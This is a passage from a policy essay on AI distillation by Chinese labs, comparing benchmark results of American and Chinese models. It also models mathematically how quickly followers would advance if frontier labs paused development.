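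This evidence can show only that nominal restrictions don't slow followers much. It doesn't show that followers can do without American models, because the bans did not keep them out. Chinese developers send their requests through resellers known as transfer stations, which SCSP describes as relays that hide where a request comes from. The best evidence of how badly Anthropic's ban failed comes from the company itself, which attributes about 190 million exchanges in 2026 to five Chinese labs. In February 2026, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that stopping distillation completely seemed almost impossible as long as labs sell access in so many places.

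### The model Anthropic did not sell

A lab can keep its outputs from distillers more reliably by not offering the model to the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could find a flaw, turn it into a usable foothold and combine several footholds into a complete attack. Anthropic later reported that it had seen no attempts to distil the model.

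AISI's tests provide a baseline. In one, called The Last Ones, models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

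If followers can't go beyond the models they can query, they should have approached the Opus models after April and stopped short of Mythos Preview. If they can, and the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI reported still held, one of them should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November. AISI warned that its figures didn't predict whether open models would repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, reports fears that they would do so within six months.

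The first claim of a match came in June. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. That was true of some narrow tests, but finding a flaw is much easier than building an attack on it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the models more broadly, giving these percentages:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
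|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks (ExploitBench) | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 |
| Moving software to another language (PortBench) | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 89.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 75.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 92.9 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |

GLM-5.2 matched Mythos Preview only in science, where every model in the table scored above 90. It did about half as well as Mythos Preview on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, so no lab could have trained on it. Zhipu had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. Public test scores can apparently make a follower look closer to the frontier than it is.

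Kimi K3 followed in July and did somewhat better. In a joint evaluation with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that K3 averaged 17 steps of The Last Ones and finished it once in ten attempts. K3 was just ahead of Opus 4.6, then five months old, but behind the first version of Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 tasks.

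The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this result. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a student trained on Claude's public outputs would see plenty of ordinary programming but very few exploits. It would then do well on general tests and badly at hacking, as K3 did. The institutes also switched off such filters on the American models before testing them, so the tests measured skills a distiller could hardly have copied. The argument is good because it predicts where a dependent model should be weak, but K3 would have the same weakness if Moonshot had given it little practice at hacking.

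### How Zhipu nearly caught up

A month later, another Chinese lab had largely overcome the weakness. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. According to Zhipu's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2 and all its improvements came from later training, yet it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of building cyberattacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Zhipu's page calls the skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as training grew. Both may be right, since the practice could have had a larger effect than Zhipu planned for.

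In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with this ability "have now arrived". By success rate in these tests, a follower took a little over four months to nearly match a model it could not query.

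Some other measurements make the match look less complete. AsiaOne also reports a US government estimate that GLM-5.3 trails the leading American systems by about four months. This roughly agrees with Anthropic, since Mythos Preview appeared in April, four months before August. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 is where the closed frontier was 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. That would be January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

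Mythos Preview had also improved in the meantime. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a version tested in May finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the April version. It also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. A follower that matched the April version in August would still have been behind the May version.

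By August, Zhipu seems to have come close to Mythos Preview at turning a known flaw into a working attack, though it was probably still behind at carrying out a long operation. Anthropic has an interest in presenting an unrestricted Chinese model as dangerous, which is a reason to treat its comparison with care. But the comparison fits poorly with Anthropic's own argument about distillation, because Zhipu could not have copied the ability from Mythos Preview.

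Zhipu could have learned from other American models. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 to the public that same spring, and AISI counts GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CAISI's hacking puzzles and almost equalled it on PortBench, so a fairly close substitute for the model Anthropic withheld was on sale. The American agencies accuse Zhipu of distilling GPT-5.5.

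Filters on the public models, like those that had stopped Zhipu's attempt on Fable, probably kept the company from collecting many complete attacks, so practice is the likelier source of that skill. The underlying programming ability may have come partly from other models' outputs. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test of hard software projects, where GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. Several American models that Zhipu could query were good at such work, and the "later training" mentioned on Zhipu's page can include supervised fine-tuning on their outputs as well as reinforcement learning.

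Mythos Preview is still the best test available. It is evidence that a follower can acquire an ability before a leader sells access to it. It doesn't show whether Zhipu would have been as quick without a recent American model to learn from, because Zhipu always had one.

### Reasoning from scratch

A developer could answer part of the question by deliberately training a model without other models' outputs. Microsoft said that a 2026 model had developed its reasoning from scratch and had not learned it from another model's traces. If that is true, a second company has done what DeepSeek showed was possible with R1-Zero.

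The difficulty is cleaning the training data. People have posted enormous numbers of reasoning traces on the web since R1 came out, and a developer has to find and remove them from trillions of tokens. If one token in 100,000 still came from such traces in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's (5.5 trillion tokens), that would be 55 million tokens. This is about 6,000 traces of the average length in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, six times as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used for s1. Traces scattered through pretraining have much less effect than the same traces concentrated in a final stage of training, but nobody knows how much less. DeepSeek's trial avoids this problem because it used an Alibaba model from before o1, and reinforcement learning alone produced a real but much smaller gain in that trial.

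Microsoft is also a poor proxy for a Chinese follower, because it can buy as many of the best chips as it can pay for. The usual argument for dependence is that distillation makes up for a lack of chips. Success at Microsoft would show that a lab can train a reasoning model without distilling another model's outputs, but a lab with a tenth of the compute might still need distillation to do so as quickly.

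### Volume and performance

Anthropic's counts and the independent results don't show that the labs that took the most outputs from Claude tend to have the best models. We would expect that pattern if Claude's outputs were driving the labs' progress.

| Lab | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Independent result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 by February 2026, 12.1 million in July | V4 Pro in April: 8 months behind the frontier |
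| Zhipu | 3.4 million in June and July | GLM-5.2 in June: level with a model 6 months older |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million by February, 23 million from May to July | Kimi K3 in July: 158 on Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5 163 |

Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* notes that V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had yet assessed. By then Anthropic had attributed over 20 times as many exchanges to Moonshot, and over 80 times as many to MiniMax, as to DeepSeek. Two months later the best open model was probably Zhipu's, by CAISI's assessment, and Anthropic had not yet accused Zhipu of anything. Alibaba had by far the most exchanges, at 151 million, yet AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as the open models most likely to lead in cybersecurity. However, Alibaba has lately kept more of its models closed, so a comparison of open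 models may leave out its best work.

Compute might explain some of this. Zhipu spent about 1.6 times as much a month on compute as MiniMax in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. Zhipu also had fewer detected exchanges, yet it made the stronger open model. This is consistent with compute mattering more than Claude's outputs, but the comparison covers only two companies.

The pattern is suggestive at most, because Anthropic's counts exclude untraced traffic and any use of other companies' models, and its count for Zhipu covers only 17 days. A lab with few recorded exchanges with Claude, such as DeepSeek in April, may have had as much help from frontier models as any other lab.

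DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July can't have improved a model that CAISI tested in April. Labs with weaker models also have more to gain from a strong teacher, so they may distil more because they are behind. The labs that distil most would then have the weakest models even if every exchange had helped them. Following one lab over time would be more informative than comparing labs. If the July exchanges helped, DeepSeek's next large model should close more of the eight-month gap than its earlier progress would suggest, though any new chips it had acquired could also explain the improvement.

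### Since September 2026

Pressure on the labs increased in September, when the American agencies and Anthropic published their findings. It isn't yet possible to tell from model scores whether this slowed the labs down. Zhipu had already finished GLM-5.3, so even the results Irregular published in late October reflect training done before then. A lab that lost access could also keep training on text it had already collected, and would run short only of examples of what newer American models do better.

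Any slowdown would probably appear first in skills that change quickly, such as long agent tasks, where Kopiczko and colleagues found that a stronger teacher made a large difference. Zhipu went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in only two months on the same base model, so a lab that needs a steady supply of new outputs could start to fall behind in models released around the end of 2026. But the US government tightened its chip restrictions in November, so a slowdown after that could come from either the restrictions or the loss of access.

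## How fast a follower would advance behind a paused frontier

Estimates of how fast followers would advance behind a paused frontier rely on arithmetic and judgement, because outsiders have seen neither a pause nor a leading Chinese lab working for long without a recent American model to learn from. Every American restriction so far has either let some access through or left a close substitute on sale. *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 open letter, drew attention to the idea of slowing AI progress so that safety research can catch up. In September of that year, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, wrote that neither of the two companies it discussed had begun a formal pause since the letter.

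### Freeze or shutdown

A pause could take two forms. In a freeze, the leading labs would stop building better models but keep selling access to the ones they have. Followers could keep distilling those models until they matched them or found nothing more to copy. In a shutdown, the labs would also stop selling access. Followers would still have the text they had already collected, and they could use one another's models, which may have absorbed some of Claude's abilities. But they couldn't use Claude to solve new tasks or grade new attempts.

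A pause seems more likely to be a freeze than a shutdown, because the labs would want to keep the income from their existing models. A government might prefer a shutdown if it thought those models were already dangerous.

### A simple model

The difference between the two is easier to see with numbers. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the leader's ability rises by $r$ every month. The follower has an own rate $a$, the speed at which it would advance with nothing to learn from a leader. It also gets a pull from the leader, which is stronger the further it trails:

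$$\text{follower's speed} = a + c \times \text{gap}$$

If the follower is slower than the leader, the gap widens and the pull gets stronger. Eventually the follower moves at $r$ too, and from then on it trails by a constant lag $L$. At that point the gap is $rL$, so with $k = a/r$ for the follower's own rate as a share of the leader's,

$$c = \frac{1-k}{L}$$

Two followers could both stay exactly six months behind the leader, even if one could manage 80 per cent of the leader's speed alone and the other only 20 per cent. Their release dates and test scores would look the same, so a stable lag doesn't show how much a follower depends on the leader. SCSP similarly accepts that benchmark data can't separate China's own progress from gains from distillation.

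The two followers come apart only when the leader stops. In a freeze, each starts at speed $r$ and slows towards $a$ as the gap closes. A follower with $k = 0.5$ is moving at three quarters of its old speed when it has closed half the gap, and at half its old speed when it reaches the frozen level, the best ability the leader had when it paused. Getting there takes

$$t = L \times \frac{\ln(1/k)}{1-k}$$

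If the pause removes the whole pull, the follower moves at $a$ from the first day and needs $L/k$. A shutdown would probably fall somewhere in between, because it would end distillation but not everything else that followers learn from leaders. If it removes a share $d$ of the pull, the time is

$$t = \frac{L}{m}\ln\left(1 + \frac{m}{k}\right), \qquad m = (1-d)(1-k)$$

The table gives the results for a six-month lag. In the last column, a "year of progress" is the amount the leader used to gain in 12 months.

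| Follower's own rate, as a share of the leader's | Months to the frozen level in a freeze | If half the pull ends | If all the pull ends | Months for each further year of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 50% | 8.3 | 9.7 | 12 | 24 |
| 20% | 12.1 | 16.5 | 30 | 60 |

In a freeze, the most dependent follower takes less than twice as long to catch up as the least dependent one, but four times as long to make each further year of progress. Dependence matters less for catching up because the frontier speeds up a follower most when the follower is far behind. Once the follower reaches the frozen level, it advances only at its own rate, whether or not the old models are still on sale.

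The length of the pause therefore makes a big difference. After a one-year freeze, the follower whose own rate is 80 per cent would be about four months of progress beyond the frozen level, and the one whose own rate is 20 per cent would have just reached it, so even a short freeze would eliminate the leaders' lead almost regardless of how much followers depend on them. After three years, the first follower would be 23 months beyond the frozen level, but the second, more dependent one would be only 5 months beyond it.

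A pure imitator, whose own rate of progress is zero, would never fully catch up. It would close 63 per cent of the remaining gap every six months, so after a year it would still be about three weeks of progress behind.

The leaders might also stop releasing new models but keep improving them privately. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, points out that this could slow the public frontier while preserving the American lead. To followers, it would look the same as a freeze. In the model, the leader's six-month lead would grow over a year to about 8 months against the follower whose own rate is 80 per cent, and to 12 months against the one whose own rate is 20 per cent. Labs already keep models private for short periods. For example, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

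### Distillation is only part of the pull

The pull in the model includes everything a follower gains from having someone ahead of it. Followers read the leaders' papers, hire their staff and copy their products' features. They also benefit from knowing what is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first one did.

A follower could thus advance slowly on its own and still not depend much on distillation. Banning it from Claude would slow it only a little, but a pause at the frontier would slow it a lot, because the leaders would stop showing it what to try next.

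The model also shows what would happen if distillation ended but the frontier kept moving. The follower would fall back until the rest of the pull was strong enough to match the leader's speed again, at a new lag of

$$\frac{L}{1-d}$$

where $d$ is distillation's share of the pull. If distillation made up a third of it, a six-month lag would grow to nine months and then stay there. Lambert's guess that distillation gives a Chinese lab a few months in a particular domain is consistent with a share of about that size. In this case the follower loses ground once and then advances as fast as before. Only a pause, which removes the leader's progress itself, brings its speed down permanently.

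A pause would also affect the other parts of the pull in ways the model leaves out. Leading labs might publish more, especially about safety and efficiency, while they weren't competing on new models. Researchers who wanted to keep building more capable models might leave for a lab that hadn't paused. Followers would gain from both, and neither involves distillation.

### A test from the leaders' acceleration

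A stable lag is no evidence of a follower's own rate of progress as long as the leader's speed is constant, but the leader's speed has changed. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

In the model, a follower whose own rate stays the same falls further behind when the leader speeds up. More independent followers fall further behind because they get less help from the leader's faster progress. Suppose the followers in the table were all six months behind when the acceleration began. Two years later, the one with an own rate of 80 per cent would be 11 months behind, the one with 50 per cent would be 8 months behind, and the one with 20 per cent less than 7.

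Chinese labs kept pace when the leaders sped up. Their lag has averaged seven months since 2023, and most recent estimates are shorter. So either they depend heavily on the leaders, or the rate at which they could advance on their own rose about as much as the leaders' speed did. That rate probably did rise, since reinforcement learning works for any lab that can run it, but they had OpenAI's example to follow. The episode therefore suggests that the leaders' progress greatly speeds up followers, but it provides little evidence about whether this happens through model outputs or through ideas.

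### How far behind followers are now

The times in the table are proportional to the lag, so they would be a third shorter with a four-month lag and 50% longer with a nine-month lag. Recent measurements of the lag cover nearly that whole range.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models with best closed models | 4 months on average |
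| Lambert in Interconnects, July 2026 | Kimi K3 with the frontier | perhaps 3 to 5 months |

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), estimates how much Kimi K3's measured lag depends on the choice of tests. On Epoch AI's index, K3 fell between two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. On the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, it was only about a month and a half behind. Agent work and short coding problems, which developers can train for fairly easily, make up 58 per cent of that index. Epoch AI's index is probably the better guide to general ability because it gives more weight to difficult tests and doesn't use hand-chosen weights.

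The lag also differs between short and long tasks. *Import AI 465*, from an Anthropic co-founder's newsletter (Clark, 2026), reports that AISI found GLM-5.2 closest to Claude Opus 4.6, a model 4.3 months older, on narrow cybersecurity tests. The gap was somewhat larger on long simulated attacks.

Differences in test scores can't be compared with these figures. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Such a gap is a poor guide to time, because gaining the last few points on a difficult test can take longer than gaining all the earlier ones.

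A lag in months can also be misleading about how long a follower would need to catch up, because it measures how long ago the leaders reached the follower's present level. If the leaders have moved quickly since then, the follower has a large gap to close. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index. Gaining 8 points would take about four months at the pace scaling01 estimated for Anthropic, 25 points a year, but seven months at Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, even if Moonshot doesn't slow down. The seven-month figure is more relevant to a pause.

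This also means the lag isn't really stable. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese labs as a group never catch the American frontier, although Zhipu, at 16.2 points a year, has been improving slightly faster than OpenAI. These estimates depend on a few models and preliminary scores, so the differences between labs could easily change with the next release.

### What would set a follower's own rate

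Compute probably affects a follower's speed most, but its growth matters more than its amount. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, estimated that America had ten times as much compute as China and that this was worth a lead of one to two years. If both countries' compute grew equally fast, and progress depended on nothing else, China would stay one to two years behind but advance at the same speed as America.

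Epoch AI leans towards something like this explanation. It guesses that the capability gap hasn't changed much over the years because the compute gap hasn't. If so, followers can keep a steady lag without the frontier pulling them along. If the frontier paused, they would reach its level after about the length of their lag and continue without slowing down.

Recent spending suggests that at least one follower's compute is growing more slowly than the leaders'. MiniMax's research spending rose about 2.4-fold in a year, while compute spending has been growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Suppose each doubling of compute adds the same amount of ability. Then MiniMax's own rate would be

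$$\frac{\ln 2.4}{\ln 3} \approx 0.8$$

of OpenAI's, and about 0.63 of Anthropic's. This is crude, because research spending isn't the same as compute and MiniMax is a small company growing from a low base. It also leaves out better training methods, many of which followers have learned from the leaders.

Part of Kimi K3's advance came from its size, which is almost twice that of DeepSeek V4. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks it should be a while before Moonshot can make such a jump again, and notes that K3's preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend. If a lab had to nearly double the size of its model to stay on trend, it would need a lot more chips to stay there next time.

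Epoch AI doesn't expect the gap between Chinese and American labs to narrow much in the next two or three years, and is much less certain about the years after that. Chinese labs can smuggle chips or rent them in foreign data centres, and a pause might make renting easier if American labs needed less computing power for training.

A shortage of computing power has pushed Chinese labs to use it more efficiently. Brookings, an American think tank, describes how Moonshot designed Kimi K2 Thinking to run with its parameters in a compact four-bit format. It says that efficiency is much more central to Chinese labs' research than to American labs', largely out of necessity. These savings affect a lab's own rate of progress because most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, so a model that needs less computing to run can generate more attempts on the same chips.

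#### Finding another teacher

A follower cut off from Claude would still have several ways to get training data. Lambert and Zyphra, as described earlier, point to reinforcement learning and paid experts. Zyphra's Beren adds that Chinese labs distil one another's models as well as American ones. They could keep doing so during a shutdown, and they wouldn't need false accounts, since Chinese providers don't exclude Chinese customers.

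This would help the weaker Chinese labs more than the strongest. If Zhipu were ahead in everything, the others could catch up with it, but Zhipu would have nobody to learn from, and the group's speed would then depend on Zhipu's. In practice, different labs lead in different skills. Kimi K3 came first in a comparison of how well models build web pages, while GLM-5.3 did better than any earlier Chinese model at building cyberattacks. Each lab could learn from the others' strengths, so the group might advance faster than any one lab would alone.

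Mutual distillation also works best when developers release their weights and show their models' reasoning. Alibaba has been moving towards closed models, though Epoch AI points out that companies often change their minds about whether to be open. A Chinese lab that was in the lead during a pause would have the same reasons to protect its outputs as Anthropic has now.

A lab can also train on its own older models' outputs. Beren suspects that Western labs do this, using text from earlier generations to pretrain the next. A leading lab would have to work this way because it has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek did it on a small scale when it used R1-Zero's solutions to train R1.

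These replacements would take more compute, but they wouldn't necessarily slow the follower permanently. If distillation saves several-fold on compute, as Epoch AI guesses, losing it could set a lab back only once. With a fourfold saving, a lab whose compute grew 2.4-fold a year would need about 19 months of growth to catch up, or less if its methods improved. It would then go on improving at its old pace. The simple model assumes that losing the pull slows the follower for good, which would be right if each new skill required a new teacher.

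#### Research assistants and explorers

Followers also use Claude as a research assistant, for programming and for building training environments. In a freeze they could keep using it through resellers, but in a shutdown they would lose it. Their own rate of progress would then fall, along with the pull from the frontier.

Follower labs would have decent replacements for some of this work. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 lead a test of writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs a model. Researchers need good kernels to test new designs cheaply, and Moonshot could use Kimi K3, its own model, to write them. Chinese models would probably be worse replacements on long projects, where they are further behind.

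It is also doubtful that a follower's own rate of progress would stay constant, because models can help with research. Epoch AI expects leaders to widen their advantage by using more copies of better models in their research. In a pause, followers would start to benefit from this instead. A follower that reached the paused frontier would have models as good at helping with research as the leaders had when they stopped, and its own rate might then rise with every improvement.

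*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, includes this possibility in a more general model of a leader and a follower. Part of its equation has the same form as the one above, with a constant and a term proportional to the technology gap. When that term is negative, diffusion and imitation tend to shrink the gap. When it is positive, better technology speeds up further progress and a lead can grow by itself. The model also includes the effects of using AI throughout the economy, with limits set by hardware and investment. Sytsma built it to study when an early lead becomes permanent. Applied to a pause, the positive case means that a follower that got ahead might keep pulling away after the leaders resumed.

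However, a follower that took the lead would have to do its own exploratory research. Epoch AI names research costs as the main reason that AI companies aren't profitable yet, and some followers may not want to pay them. It suggests that these followers may be competing to offer cheap models rather than the most capable ones, in which case a pause could lead them to spend less on new capabilities.

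Chinese labs do have the researchers to keep advancing. CEPA, another American think tank, notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, earned his degrees in China and reportedly built his research team from Chinese-trained talent. It expects China to reach advanced AI within a handful of years, whatever mix of distillation, new designs and engineering produced R1 and K3. That forecast leaves a wide range for how fast China would get there.

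### What others have estimated

Several published estimates bear on a follower's speed, but most assume that the leaders keep advancing. In July, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's trend gave 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced the model. Zhipu's trend gave 8.8 months, and the trend for Chinese models as a group gave 11. These trends formed while new American models kept arriving, so the projections show how fast the labs would reach a fixed level if new frontier models continued to speed their progress. If the frontier had stopped at Mythos Preview and Moonshot advanced at only half its usual speed on its own, the simple model would lengthen the 8.6 months to about 12.

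In a May 2026 essay on what AI leadership might look like in 2028, Anthropic argued that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The estimate combines the two measures, so it does not show how much of the lead would come from ending distillation. It also assumes that American labs continue at full speed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures.

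By late November, Chinese labs were under pressure from export controls and immature domestic chips as well as from the action against distillation, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). The Tom's Hardware article says Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind competitors. It describes followers losing help while the leaders advance, which in the simple model lengthens the lag but does not necessarily slow the followers.

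Beren goes furthest in the other direction, arguing that Chinese progress would not stop or slow substantially if American labs cut off access. That implies that followers would advance almost as fast as the leaders on their own, or at least that the boost they get from the frontier owes little to distillation. Beren gives no number, and the argument concerns losing access to models rather than a pause at the frontier. A lab that could easily do without Claude could still be slowed if the leaders stopped showing which ideas work.

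The mtslive article comes closest to addressing a pause. It discusses whether the United States could slow AI progress worldwide by slowing only its own labs. Citing a rough breakdown of what contributed to Kimi K3 by Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, the article concludes that slower progress at the American frontier would plausibly slow open models elsewhere too. It describes this conclusion as speculation without much empirical grounding.

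None of these estimates isolates distillation's effect on a follower's speed behind a paused frontier. The mtslive article proposes measuring what proportion of each non-American release derives from the public capabilities of American models. That figure would help, but it would describe a finished model's level of capability. To measure a follower's own rate of progress, researchers would have to observe at least two generations of its models, with no new releases from the leaders in between.
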